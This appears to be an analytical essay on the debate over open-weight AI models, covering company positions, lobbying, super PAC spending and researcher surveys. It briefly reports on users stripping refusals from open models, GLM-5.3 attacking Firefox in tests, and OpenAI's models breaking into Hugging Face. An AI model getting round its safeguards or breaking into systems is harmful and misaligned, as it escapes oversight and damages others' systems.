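After releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019, OpenAI didn't release another open language model for six years. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld even the model's size. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its work so openly, and that publishing extremely powerful AI made no sense. There was little evidence then that any language model had helped anyone do serious harm. OpenAI had begun charging for ChatGPT in February and had just received a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft.

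Sutskever said that competition was then a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety, but that this would change as models became more powerful. This admission makes his concern about safety more believable, because someone using safety as a cover for commercial motives would be unlikely to rank it second. He also predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but three years later his former company signed a letter in favour of open weights.

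The first sign of a reversal came on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source, though not all his colleagues agreed. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to competition, since R1 had shown that a free model could compete with OpenAI's but not that free models were safe.

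The way OpenAI released gpt-oss that August is better evidence that risk mattered. The company had defined its danger level before running the worst-case test, and it published results that could have come out badly. But OpenAI gave up little by releasing gpt-oss, which was weaker than its best closed models and came out two days before GPT-5. The release is therefore consistent with following either the evidence or profit.

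OpenAI was also missing at first from the July 2026 letter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July, the day before the letter appeared, that the company believed "in access", but he did not oppose a ban outright. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and the evidence about risk is unlikely to have changed in that time.

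Signing the letter looks like a statement against OpenAI's interest. Chinese labs were threatening to turn America's best models into "expensive niche products", as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) put it, and a ban would have removed some of OpenAI's competition. But Forlini suggests that OpenAI also had an interest in signing. It had needed to work closely with the government before releasing its own Sol model in June, and may have feared officials who decide which models companies can offer. It was also under pressure to explain how its models had broken into Hugging Face, which also signed the letter. Signing was an easy way to address both problems, and it left OpenAI free to keep its best weights private.

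### Dean Ball

Ball has written or spoken about open models while working for most of his several employers, which makes his views easier to separate from his jobs. In *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay apparently from early 2024, he argued that weakening open-source AI would make a bad AI outcome more likely. He expected open models to spread AI's benefits, help safety researchers, and serve people such as historians whose documents contain language that closed models refuse to handle. He wanted the law to punish misuse, and he liked the idea of making cloud companies verify their customers. He left biological and chemical weapons for a later essay.

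According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, he then became a prominent critic of SB 1047 while at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. A year later he supported its successor, SB 53, and called it a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025, the abilities of reasoning models had impressed him. These models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem in steps before they answer.

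This is the clearest apparent case of learning among the three. Ball, a sceptic of regulation, moved towards it after AI improved, and had no obvious financial reason to do so. But the bill had also changed: Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes SB 53 as much weaker than SB 1047. Ball had also told a Lawfare podcast, soon after SB 1047 was vetoed, that transparency about safety plans was a good idea. He may have been supporting the part of the old bill that he had always liked, having decided because of reasoning models that it was urgent enough for a law. Since SB 53 does not restrict publishing weights, his support for it is little evidence of whether he had come to think open models more dangerous.

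In his interview with Wiblin, Ball said he had originally defended open source because he feared that AI companies would become too powerful, but had publicly emphasised innovation because that made sense to people at the time. He then said, "Maybe open source is actually terrible. I don't know." He also struggled to imagine how anyone could make money by training a $10 billion model and giving away the weights, though he hoped someone would find a way.

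He was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In June 2026 he announced his move to OpenAI, saying he wanted to help shape a new kind of institution (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). His doubts about the economics of open weights predate the job by about nine months, so the job cannot have created them. The doubts could have helped him get the job, since companies tend to hire people whose views they find acceptable.

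By July 2026 he had become more confident. He had earlier said he did not know, but now he called a world dominated by open weights a probable route to "full AI communism". Kimi K3 had appeared the day before, and he had a new employer, so we cannot tell from the timing which influenced him more. Evidence of danger was evidently not the reason, because he thought such models made the world only slightly more dangerous.

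Parts of the post were awkward for OpenAI. Ball ridiculed the idea of a ban and wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's quality, according to the copy on bubbles.town. Nathan Lambert warned in Interconnects that many commentators had an incentive to play down the best open models, but Ball did not play them down. His remarks make it less likely that he was just repeating his employer's case. It would be stronger evidence if he left OpenAI and kept the same views.

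### Positions that stayed the same

Among supporters of limits, Dario Amodei has changed his position little. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that publishing ever larger models was a dangerous path. He made much the same point in July 2026, when Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the open-weights letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes the company's strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners.

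Anthropic's commercial interest has stayed the same too, since it has sold access to closed models throughout, so its consistency cannot show whether it follows evidence. Its safety policy is more informative. In 2023 Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached certain dangerous abilities. In May 2025 it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4, at its own expense, because it could not rule out that the model had such abilities. But the company can play down a risk when its own products are at stake. In June 2026 it disputed the seriousness of a security weakness that the White House had flagged, though it may have been right. Amodei has not set a standard as clear as the one in the safety policy for the test results that would satisfy him about an open model.

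Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has supported openness just as consistently. In October 2023 it organised a public statement that acknowledged the risks of open models but argued that closed ones carried risks too and that openness would make AI safer. In July 2026 it signed the open-weights letter, appearing on the longer list of signatories that Microsoft published. Mozilla earns most of its money from a search agreement with Google and does not sell a frontier model. It also has something to lose, since GLM-5.3 learned to attack Firefox in Epoch AI's October tests. If Mozilla changed its view after those tests, or explained in detail why it had not, that would reveal more about how it responds to evidence than its July signature does.

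Fight for the Future, an American digital-rights group, has campaigned against Meta's business model for years. On the day Zuckerberg published his August essay, Fight for the Future (2026) called the essay self-serving and full of ridiculous claims, but said that "unfortunately" it had to agree with him about open source. Siding with an opponent is good evidence that the group was sincere rather than self-interested. It does not show that the group had weighed the evidence on hacking, because someone who supports decentralisation on principle would have said the same whatever the tests found.

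### Supporters of openness who study the danger

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers trying to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. It signed the July 2026 letter too, so its general position has not changed. But its researchers worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study on filtering dangerous biology out of training data. They started from the critics' strongest point, that users can remove an open model's refusals.

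The research also served EleutherAI's cause, since a safer way to publish models helps everyone who wants to publish them. It is still good evidence that the researchers engaged with the risks, because the experiment could have failed and they reported a serious weakness in their own method. If the method fails on much larger models, people who relied on it to defend open releases will have a specific reason to reconsider.

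Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, defended the release of large language models in 2021 on the grounds that safety researchers needed them. By 2023 he was running an AI safety startup and campaigning to stop companies from training more powerful models. His former colleagues had access to the same public evidence and continued to publish models, so evidence alone does not determine people's positions.

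Lambert, who has spent years building open models, comes closer than most supporters of openness to stating a threshold. His newsletter company signed the July letter, and he thought that even an open release of Claude Mythos that month would have done relatively minor harm. But he also conceded that it was much safer for the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones caught up, and that publishing a model "truly alone at the frontier" would pose serious risks. By that standard, Kimi K3 was acceptable because closed models were still ahead of it.

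## What lobbying and campaign money show

A company's spending on lobbyists and campaign advertisements ought to be a better guide to what it wants than its public praise of open models or warnings about them, which cost nothing. American law makes companies disclose much of this spending but rarely requires them to disclose what they asked for, and the two largest campaign networks in AI hardly mention model weights.

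### What a lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists files a report with Congress every quarter. Outside lobbying firms file one for each client. A lobbyist named Mehlman, for example, works for both IBM and a16z, according to Bloomberg Government. The filer names the client and the lobbyists, gives the total amount of money to the nearest $10,000, and lists the subjects and bills discussed and the agencies contacted. It does not have to say which side it took or how it divided the money among the subjects.

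In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia and Anthropic both reported lobbying on export controls, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Nvidia wanted looser controls and Anthropic wanted tighter ones. Anthropic also listed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made American chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones. Anthropic supported the bill in public and Nvidia opposed it, but the filings do not show which side either company took.

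Public endorsements are more informative. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill on frontier models that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. A few weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI endorsed a less strict version with neither provision, Axios reported.

Meta spends more on lobbying than any other big technology company. It spent nearly $80,000 a day between January and March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was still ahead in the third quarter. Most of the other figures below come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic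 now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The combined figure in the last row is from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying | Some subjects it listed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million, $5.99 million and $5.9 million in the first three quarters of 2026 | Child safety, privacy, AI transparency |
| Amazon | $4.36 million in the second quarter of 2026 | Trade, export controls |
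| Google | $3.57 million in the second quarter of 2026 | Trade, export controls |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million in the second quarter of 2026 | Trade, export controls |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million and $1.97 million in the first two quarters of 2026 | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards |
| OpenAI | $1 million and $1.2 million in the first two quarters of 2026 | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity |
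| Nvidia | $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026 | Export control reform (in 2025) |
| a16z | $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025 | AI, digital assets, tax |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | About $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026 | |

The last row is not comparable with the others. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the three companies' spending rose 23% from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The figures in The Next Web add up to only $4.4 million. POGO is probably counting items that The Next Web leaves out, such as fees reported by outside firms. The upward trend is clearer than the exact amounts. Anthropic, for example, spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

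Much of this money has nothing to do with open weights, since Meta also lobbies on child safety and a16z on cryptocurrency. The filings don't show whether Meta spent $50,000 or $5 million on open models last summer.

Spending is also a poor measure of influence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent over 50% more than Nvidia. But Nvidia had won approval to sell its H200 chips to China, while Anthropic could not prevent the June shutdown of its models. Jensen Huang could talk to officials without registering, because the law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. Issue One, a political reform group, notes that Huang, Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg gained positions inside the administration's policymaking apparatus.

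A company can spend little on lobbying even when it has a lot at stake. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Nvidia raised its lobbying budget to $4.9 million when the ban on selling its most advanced chips to China was costing it an estimated $50 billion in sales. The budget was about one ten-thousandth of the sales Nvidia hoped to gain.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic lobby against open models?

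In July 2026 The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions. The report opens with models from China, and The Decoder also describes the lobbying as directed at Chinese open models. The Decoder said cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on both companies' prices. The Times story circulated under a broader Techmeme headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic quietly lobby Washington regulators to restrict open-source AI models*.

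OpenAI had already told Axios that it saw open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework it did not describe. Its spokesperson said progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". Neither Brockman nor Amodei publicly supported a ban, according to Fortune (2026) and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

None of these statements contradicts the Times report. A company can oppose a ban and still ask officials to punish distillation, keep Chinese models out of government contracts, or require tests that a Chinese developer would struggle to arrange. Anthropic openly asks for action on distillation and for mandatory tests, so the report reveals little about the company except that it also makes its case in private.

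The Times report is more awkward for OpenAI, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights. The letter does not mention China, so OpenAI could also ask officials to restrict Kimi K3 without contradicting it, though many other signatories would feel misled. The Times relied on anonymous sources, and the companies' lobbying reports could not confirm the story, because a filer that lists "open-source AI" does not have to say whether it wants more or less of it.

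### Who signed the July letter

More than 270 companies and other organisations had signed Nvidia's letter by 3 August 2026. Most have one main business, though many do several things.

| Main business | Some of the signatories | How open models affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Groq, Cadence | More organisations run models and need chips |
| Cloud computing and hosting | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | They can charge for running models that somebody else trained |
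| Applications and software tools | Uber, Zoom, Notion, SAP, Palantir | They pay less for AI and depend less on one supplier |
| Open models | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Nous Research | A restriction could end their business |
| Closed models | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | They face free competitors |
| Investors | a16z, General Catalyst, Y Combinator, 1789 Capital | The startups they own can build products more cheaply |
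| Non-profit groups | The Linux Foundation, EleutherAI | Little direct effect on income |

Companies that make applications and software tools are by far the largest group of signatories. Open models cut costs or increase sales for nearly all of the businesses on the list, so commercial interest explains their signatures better than ideology does. It is hard to name a political belief shared by Siemens, Comcast, Coinbase, Mozilla and 1789 Capital, a firm whose partners include Donald Trump Jr. Conviction is the more natural explanation for EleutherAI and the other non-profits.

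This overstates how well commercial interest predicts signing, because the list includes only those who signed. Oracle rents out servers and Qualcomm sells chips, so both should gain from open models, but neither signed. The Open Source Initiative and the Allen Institute for AI, two of the most committed supporters of openness, did not sign either. Perhaps nobody asked them. Without knowing who refused, we cannot say how much better than chance either commercial interest or support for openness predicts signing.

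The companies that sell closed models are a more useful group to examine because signing seems to go against their commercial interest. If they simply followed that interest, they would all have refused. Of the four American companies best known for selling closed frontier models, only Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed.

Google is the easiest of the three to explain. It sells access to its closed Gemini models, but it also publishes the open-weight Gemma series and earns money when cloud customers run open models. The Decoder adds that many backers of the letter want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google could be one of them.

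Amazon is a hard case because it had financial interests on both sides. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, so a large fall in the price of closed models would hurt it as a shareholder. But its cloud business rents out machines for both open and closed models, so it can profit whichever its customers prefer. Amazon signed the letter, which suggests that it cared more about being able to host every kind of model than about protecting Anthropic from competition, or that it expected the letter to do Anthropic little harm.

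OpenAI has no comparable cloud business, and the price of its models is directly at stake. It may have signed to improve its relations with officials, but a refusal could have been explained just as plausibly. A commercial theory that can explain either decision is little help in predicting which one a company will make.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is more informative. Both earn their money mainly from closed models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, but they made different choices about signing. This is modest evidence that the decision depended on more than a company's source of income. Anthropic's more pessimistic view of the risks could explain the difference, and so could OpenAI's greater need to repair its reputation that month.

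The responses to the NTIA's 2024 consultation on open weights would allow a better test of whether respondents' estimates of risk affect their positions. The agency received more than 300, including the Abundance Institute's comment on free speech, and the letters show each respondent's position and reasons. One could record what each respondent sold, how dangerous it thought open models were, and what it recommended. If the more worried companies wanted more limits than others with similar businesses, that would be good evidence that estimates of risk affect positions. Even then, a company might exaggerate or play down a danger to support the policy it already wanted.

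### Two networks of super PACs

In the 2026 elections, the AI industry financed two rival networks of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can accept unlimited donations and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate's campaign.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | a16z, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, through a non-profit called Public First Action |
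| Known sums | $125 million from those donors | $40 million from Anthropic to the non-profit |
| Stated aim | Light regulation, with one national framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

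The sums in the table come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, by Koltai (2026) of the investigative group Bellingcat. The networks' own announcements are less reliable. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a CNBC analysis posted by Rep. Lieu's office, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it raised a little over $50 million that year. The larger figure probably included pledges.

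Leading the Future depends on very few donors. Its main committee raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from a16z and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation raised vast sums (WYSU (2026)). It gave another $20 million in July. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. This condition may have little effect, since the group can use that money for research or lobbying and spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

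Both networks make their money difficult to trace. Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future has an affiliated non-profit that can also withhold its donors' names, and it sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

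Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have spent millions on campaigns. A tracker run by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, showed in July that Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million on candidates and Public First $20.8 million. Leading the Future had the larger reserves, with $51 million left to spend. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants stricter AI rules, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, but that is not true of campaign spending.

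The donors to Leading the Future have different interests in open weights. a16z is one of the keenest supporters of open weights among the signers of the July letter, and it invests in startups that build on them. OpenAI, Brockman's company, mostly sells access to closed models. They can cooperate because both dislike having to obey many different state laws, and the network campaigns on that issue. Donations to it are therefore good evidence of what the donors think about state regulation, but almost no evidence of whether they want developers to publish weights.

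Public First does not campaign directly on open weights either. Its stated aims fit Anthropic's long-standing views on safety, and critics cited by Citation Needed suggest that those aims would also help Anthropic's business. White told NPR that the contest between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. The donors are commercial rivals, but Anthropic is funding a campaign for rules that it would have to obey itself, which is less obviously selfish than paying to avoid them. It could still benefit if rivals found the rules harder to meet.

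A large donation does not prove that the donor is sincere. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). An investor with $10 billion in AI would recoup a $25 million donation if it raised the value of those investments by 0.25%. People with that much at stake might give the same amount whether or not they believed in the cause.

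### Advertisements that leave out AI

Most of the money paid for advertisements about subjects other than AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future paid both for Think Big to praise a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and for American Mission to call a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did much the same, supporting or criticising President Trump depending on the audience.

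In June, ArcaMax reported that both networks had mostly stayed out of each other's races and avoided AI in their advertisements. In one exception, Public First Action ran an advertisement in Tennessee supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework. In another, Defending Our Values backed Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Chip controls are one of Anthropic's main causes, so the Nebraska advertisements are better evidence of what the network's donors want than most of the others.

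The networks presumably left AI out of their advertisements because advertisements about Trump win more votes. The advertisements may also be aimed at the candidates. Politicians have a reason to listen to a network's lobbyists if they know it helped them or might spend millions against them next time. Voters who chose a candidate for opposing Trump have not endorsed any policy on AI, let alone one on model weights.

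### New York and the November results

The networks fought each other openly in one race, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts spending by all groups supporting him at $19 million. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower combined figure for the two networks, $21.3 million, which was about 42% of their total spending on primaries.

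Bores, Leading the Future's target, lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. If Leading the Future wanted to warn other politicians against regulating AI, Lasher's win weakened that warning.

The networks became more cautious afterwards. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who thinks they had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

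Across the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, though Republicans did badly in general that night. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some Democratic victories partly to anger about data centres. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

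The networks' overall win rates are less informative than their results in close races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry network that Leading the Future copied, could advertise a success rate of about 92% because it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite. It won only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Public First's record is also hard to judge without knowing how many of its candidates would have won anyway. It looked impressive in July, when Bores was the only one of the 11 to have lost.

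The losses also don't show that the money had no effect, since a losing candidate might have done even worse without it. Spending can also influence legislators whose opponents it never funded. White thinks much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from fear, and that its expensive defeats have reduced that power. The same may now happen to Leading the Future, which still has just over $20 million.

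On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. They were voting on buildings in their own communities, and someone who objects to a data centre's noise or electricity use may have no opinion about who should be allowed to download a model.

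## What surveys of developers, researchers and founders show

Several researchers have surveyed technology founders and people who publish AI research. The results cast doubt on the idea that tech culture as a whole is libertarian. They are less useful for determining whether fear of harm, political conviction or commercial interest shapes what people want done about open models, because researchers have rarely asked the same people about all of these.

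### Are technology founders libertarians?

In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed people who had founded or run technology companies. In February 2017 they wrote to 4,245 of them, drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of the industry. They received 691 responses (16%) and analysed the 603 from American citizens and residents, most of whom were millionaires. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 campaign donors and 1,636 members of the public.

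One survey question described a society in which government "does nothing except provide national defense and police protection", leaving people free to earn what they could. Among founders, 23.5% said they would like to live there, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors and 5.1% of Democratic donors. The question is a rough measure of libertarianism, since 43.8% of Democrats in the general public also agreed, many of them probably because they liked the idea of being left alone more than the idea of abolishing public schools.

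Another question offered four combinations of regulation and redistribution.

| Preferred policy | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, but do not regulate business tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Do both | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |
| Regulate tightly, but do not redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

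A consistent libertarian would do neither, so on both questions about a fifth of founders gave the libertarian answer. Most of the rest held views that neither American party offers. In the same survey, 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and the same share wanted government to make it easier to fire workers. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where two of the researchers worked, says in its summary that founders "look more like libertarians" on regulation.

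Founders seem to believe in letting markets set prices, rather than opposing regulation simply because it costs them money. To test this, Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group surveyed whether it was fair for Uber to charge more at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists, though founders had nothing to gain from higher flower prices. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the general public thought the florists were being unfair.

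The founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. The gap was not significantly wider for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. Computer science students at Stanford were already less supportive of regulation than biology students there, although a student who hopes to start a company has some reason to dislike regulation even before starting one.

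On the broadest question Broockman and colleagues asked, whether government regulation of business does more harm than good, founders and ordinary Democrats gave similar answers, averaging 2.61 and 2.58 on a four-point scale. Founders stood out more on narrower questions, such as those about taxi rules and dismissing staff.

The survey did not cover AI models, and some prominent investors have since changed sides. Marc Andreessen, for example, backed Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Donald Trump in 2024. The survey is still useful for interpreting the dispute over weights, because someone can argue against licensing in libertarian language without being a libertarian about anything else. The July 2026 letter's combination of light regulation and public spending is close to what most founders believed about the economy in general in 2017, though it may look odd to a libertarian.

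### What researchers think about sharing models

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) provides a baseline from before the current dispute. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, the team contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

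The survey asked each respondent how openly researchers should share three parts of a research project, chosen at random from seven. The six possible answers ran from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". While 84% chose the strictest answer for a general description of the methods, only 22% chose it for the trained model. At most about 225 people could have judged the trained model, so the 22% figure could easily be off by five points in either direction. The typical respondent thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share their models.

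This question was about good scientific conduct, so the answers cannot be read as support for or opposition to regulation. Someone who thinks publication should be optional may oppose a government ban as strongly as someone who thinks publication should be compulsory. Stallman roughly takes the view that people may keep the programs they write to themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 59% of respondents thought institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning serious discussion of the ethical implications before publishing work that might do harm. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety and among those who wanted the field to give it higher priority. The survey found no significant difference between university and company researchers in how openly they thought work should be shared.

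Both results weakly suggest that concern about harm matters more than who pays a person's salary. The evidence is weak because people can want more safety research without expecting a disaster, and an internal discussion is a much smaller imposition than needing a regulator's permission. Researchers in 2019 also stood to gain or lose little money from whether a language model was open.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They believe it is the largest survey of AI researchers. Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The team published a first account of the survey in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

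It is hard to know what respondents were agreeing to. The survey left "open source" undefined because people dispute its meaning. One respondent may have pictured downloadable weights, another a full release of code and training data, and a third may just have wanted companies to be less secretive. The statement also did not mention danger, so a person could agree with it as a general aim and still want an exception for a model that helps people make viruses.

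Two-thirds of the same researchers also wanted to hold the creators of an AI system responsible for its effects. If more than half agreed with the first statement, at least one in six must have agreed with both. "Responsible" need not mean liable in court, but the result is a problem for anyone who cites researchers' support for open models and then asks for a legal shield for the developers.

The low response rate is a serious problem for this result. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed amount to about 4.3% of the people they emailed. Enthusiasts for openness may have been more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely as everyone else, a true minority of 40% would appear in the results as a majority of 57%. Nobody knows whether that happened, but the researchers assume some self-selection.

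### How worried researchers are

In the same survey, only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks and 33% saw them as equal. It also notes that the researchers answered before reasoning models appeared.

O’Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the replies into categories.

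| Greatest worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

They take the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in public debate. The other 97% may still take the possibility seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which the group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Roughly 40% gave a chance above 10%. The two results are compatible, because someone may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry most about something they expect next year. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a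 probability hides how uncertain researchers are. Asking for a single worry, meanwhile, leaves researchers' other concerns unrecorded.

For open weights, the first row matters more than the last. Malicious use, the danger that Amodei and the government testing institutes mostly describe, was the most common answer, but nearly nine in ten researchers named something else.

Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. The first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the people in it who wanted speed may not be the ones who named those worries. People who take powerful AI seriously may therefore not want to slow it down, and enthusiasm for speed need not come from doubting the technology.

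Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers from a leading conference, and got 111 responses, or about 10%. They rated nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |
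| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |
| "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | 17% |

Respondents tended to fall into two groups. One saw AI as a tool, thought its risks were overstated and expected to be able to switch it off. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The first group also knew fewer of the terms that safety researchers use. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

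Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. It is at least as plausible that scepticism keeps people from reading it, since those who find an idea far-fetched do not usually study its vocabulary. The correlations were also modest. Familiarity with another such term had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The sample included about ten safety researchers, the group with the most distinctive views.

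None of the nine statements concerned open weights or politics. The closest was the one about switching AI off, because it is plainly untrue of a model whose weights are on thousands of other people's machines. The 35% were not asked whether they had closed models in mind.

Field also gave each person one of four short readings, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and then presented the statements again. Opinions hardly changed. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each reading, and a sample that small would miss all but large effects. The result therefore does not establish that people's views of AI are too settled for an argument to shift them.

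### Does ideology predict how dangerous people think AI is?

The closest published evidence is a doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022). Bao surveyed American AI scientists in March and April 2022 and received 2,352 usable responses, a rate of 8%. Respondents placed themselves on separate liberal-to-conservative scales for economic and social issues, and rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects.

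More conservative scientists expected slightly less harm and slightly more benefit. Scientists who were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more economically conservative perceived about 0.07 standard deviations less risk. For social conservatism, the difference was 0.11. These effects are so small that knowing a scientist's politics would barely improve a guess about how much harm they expected.

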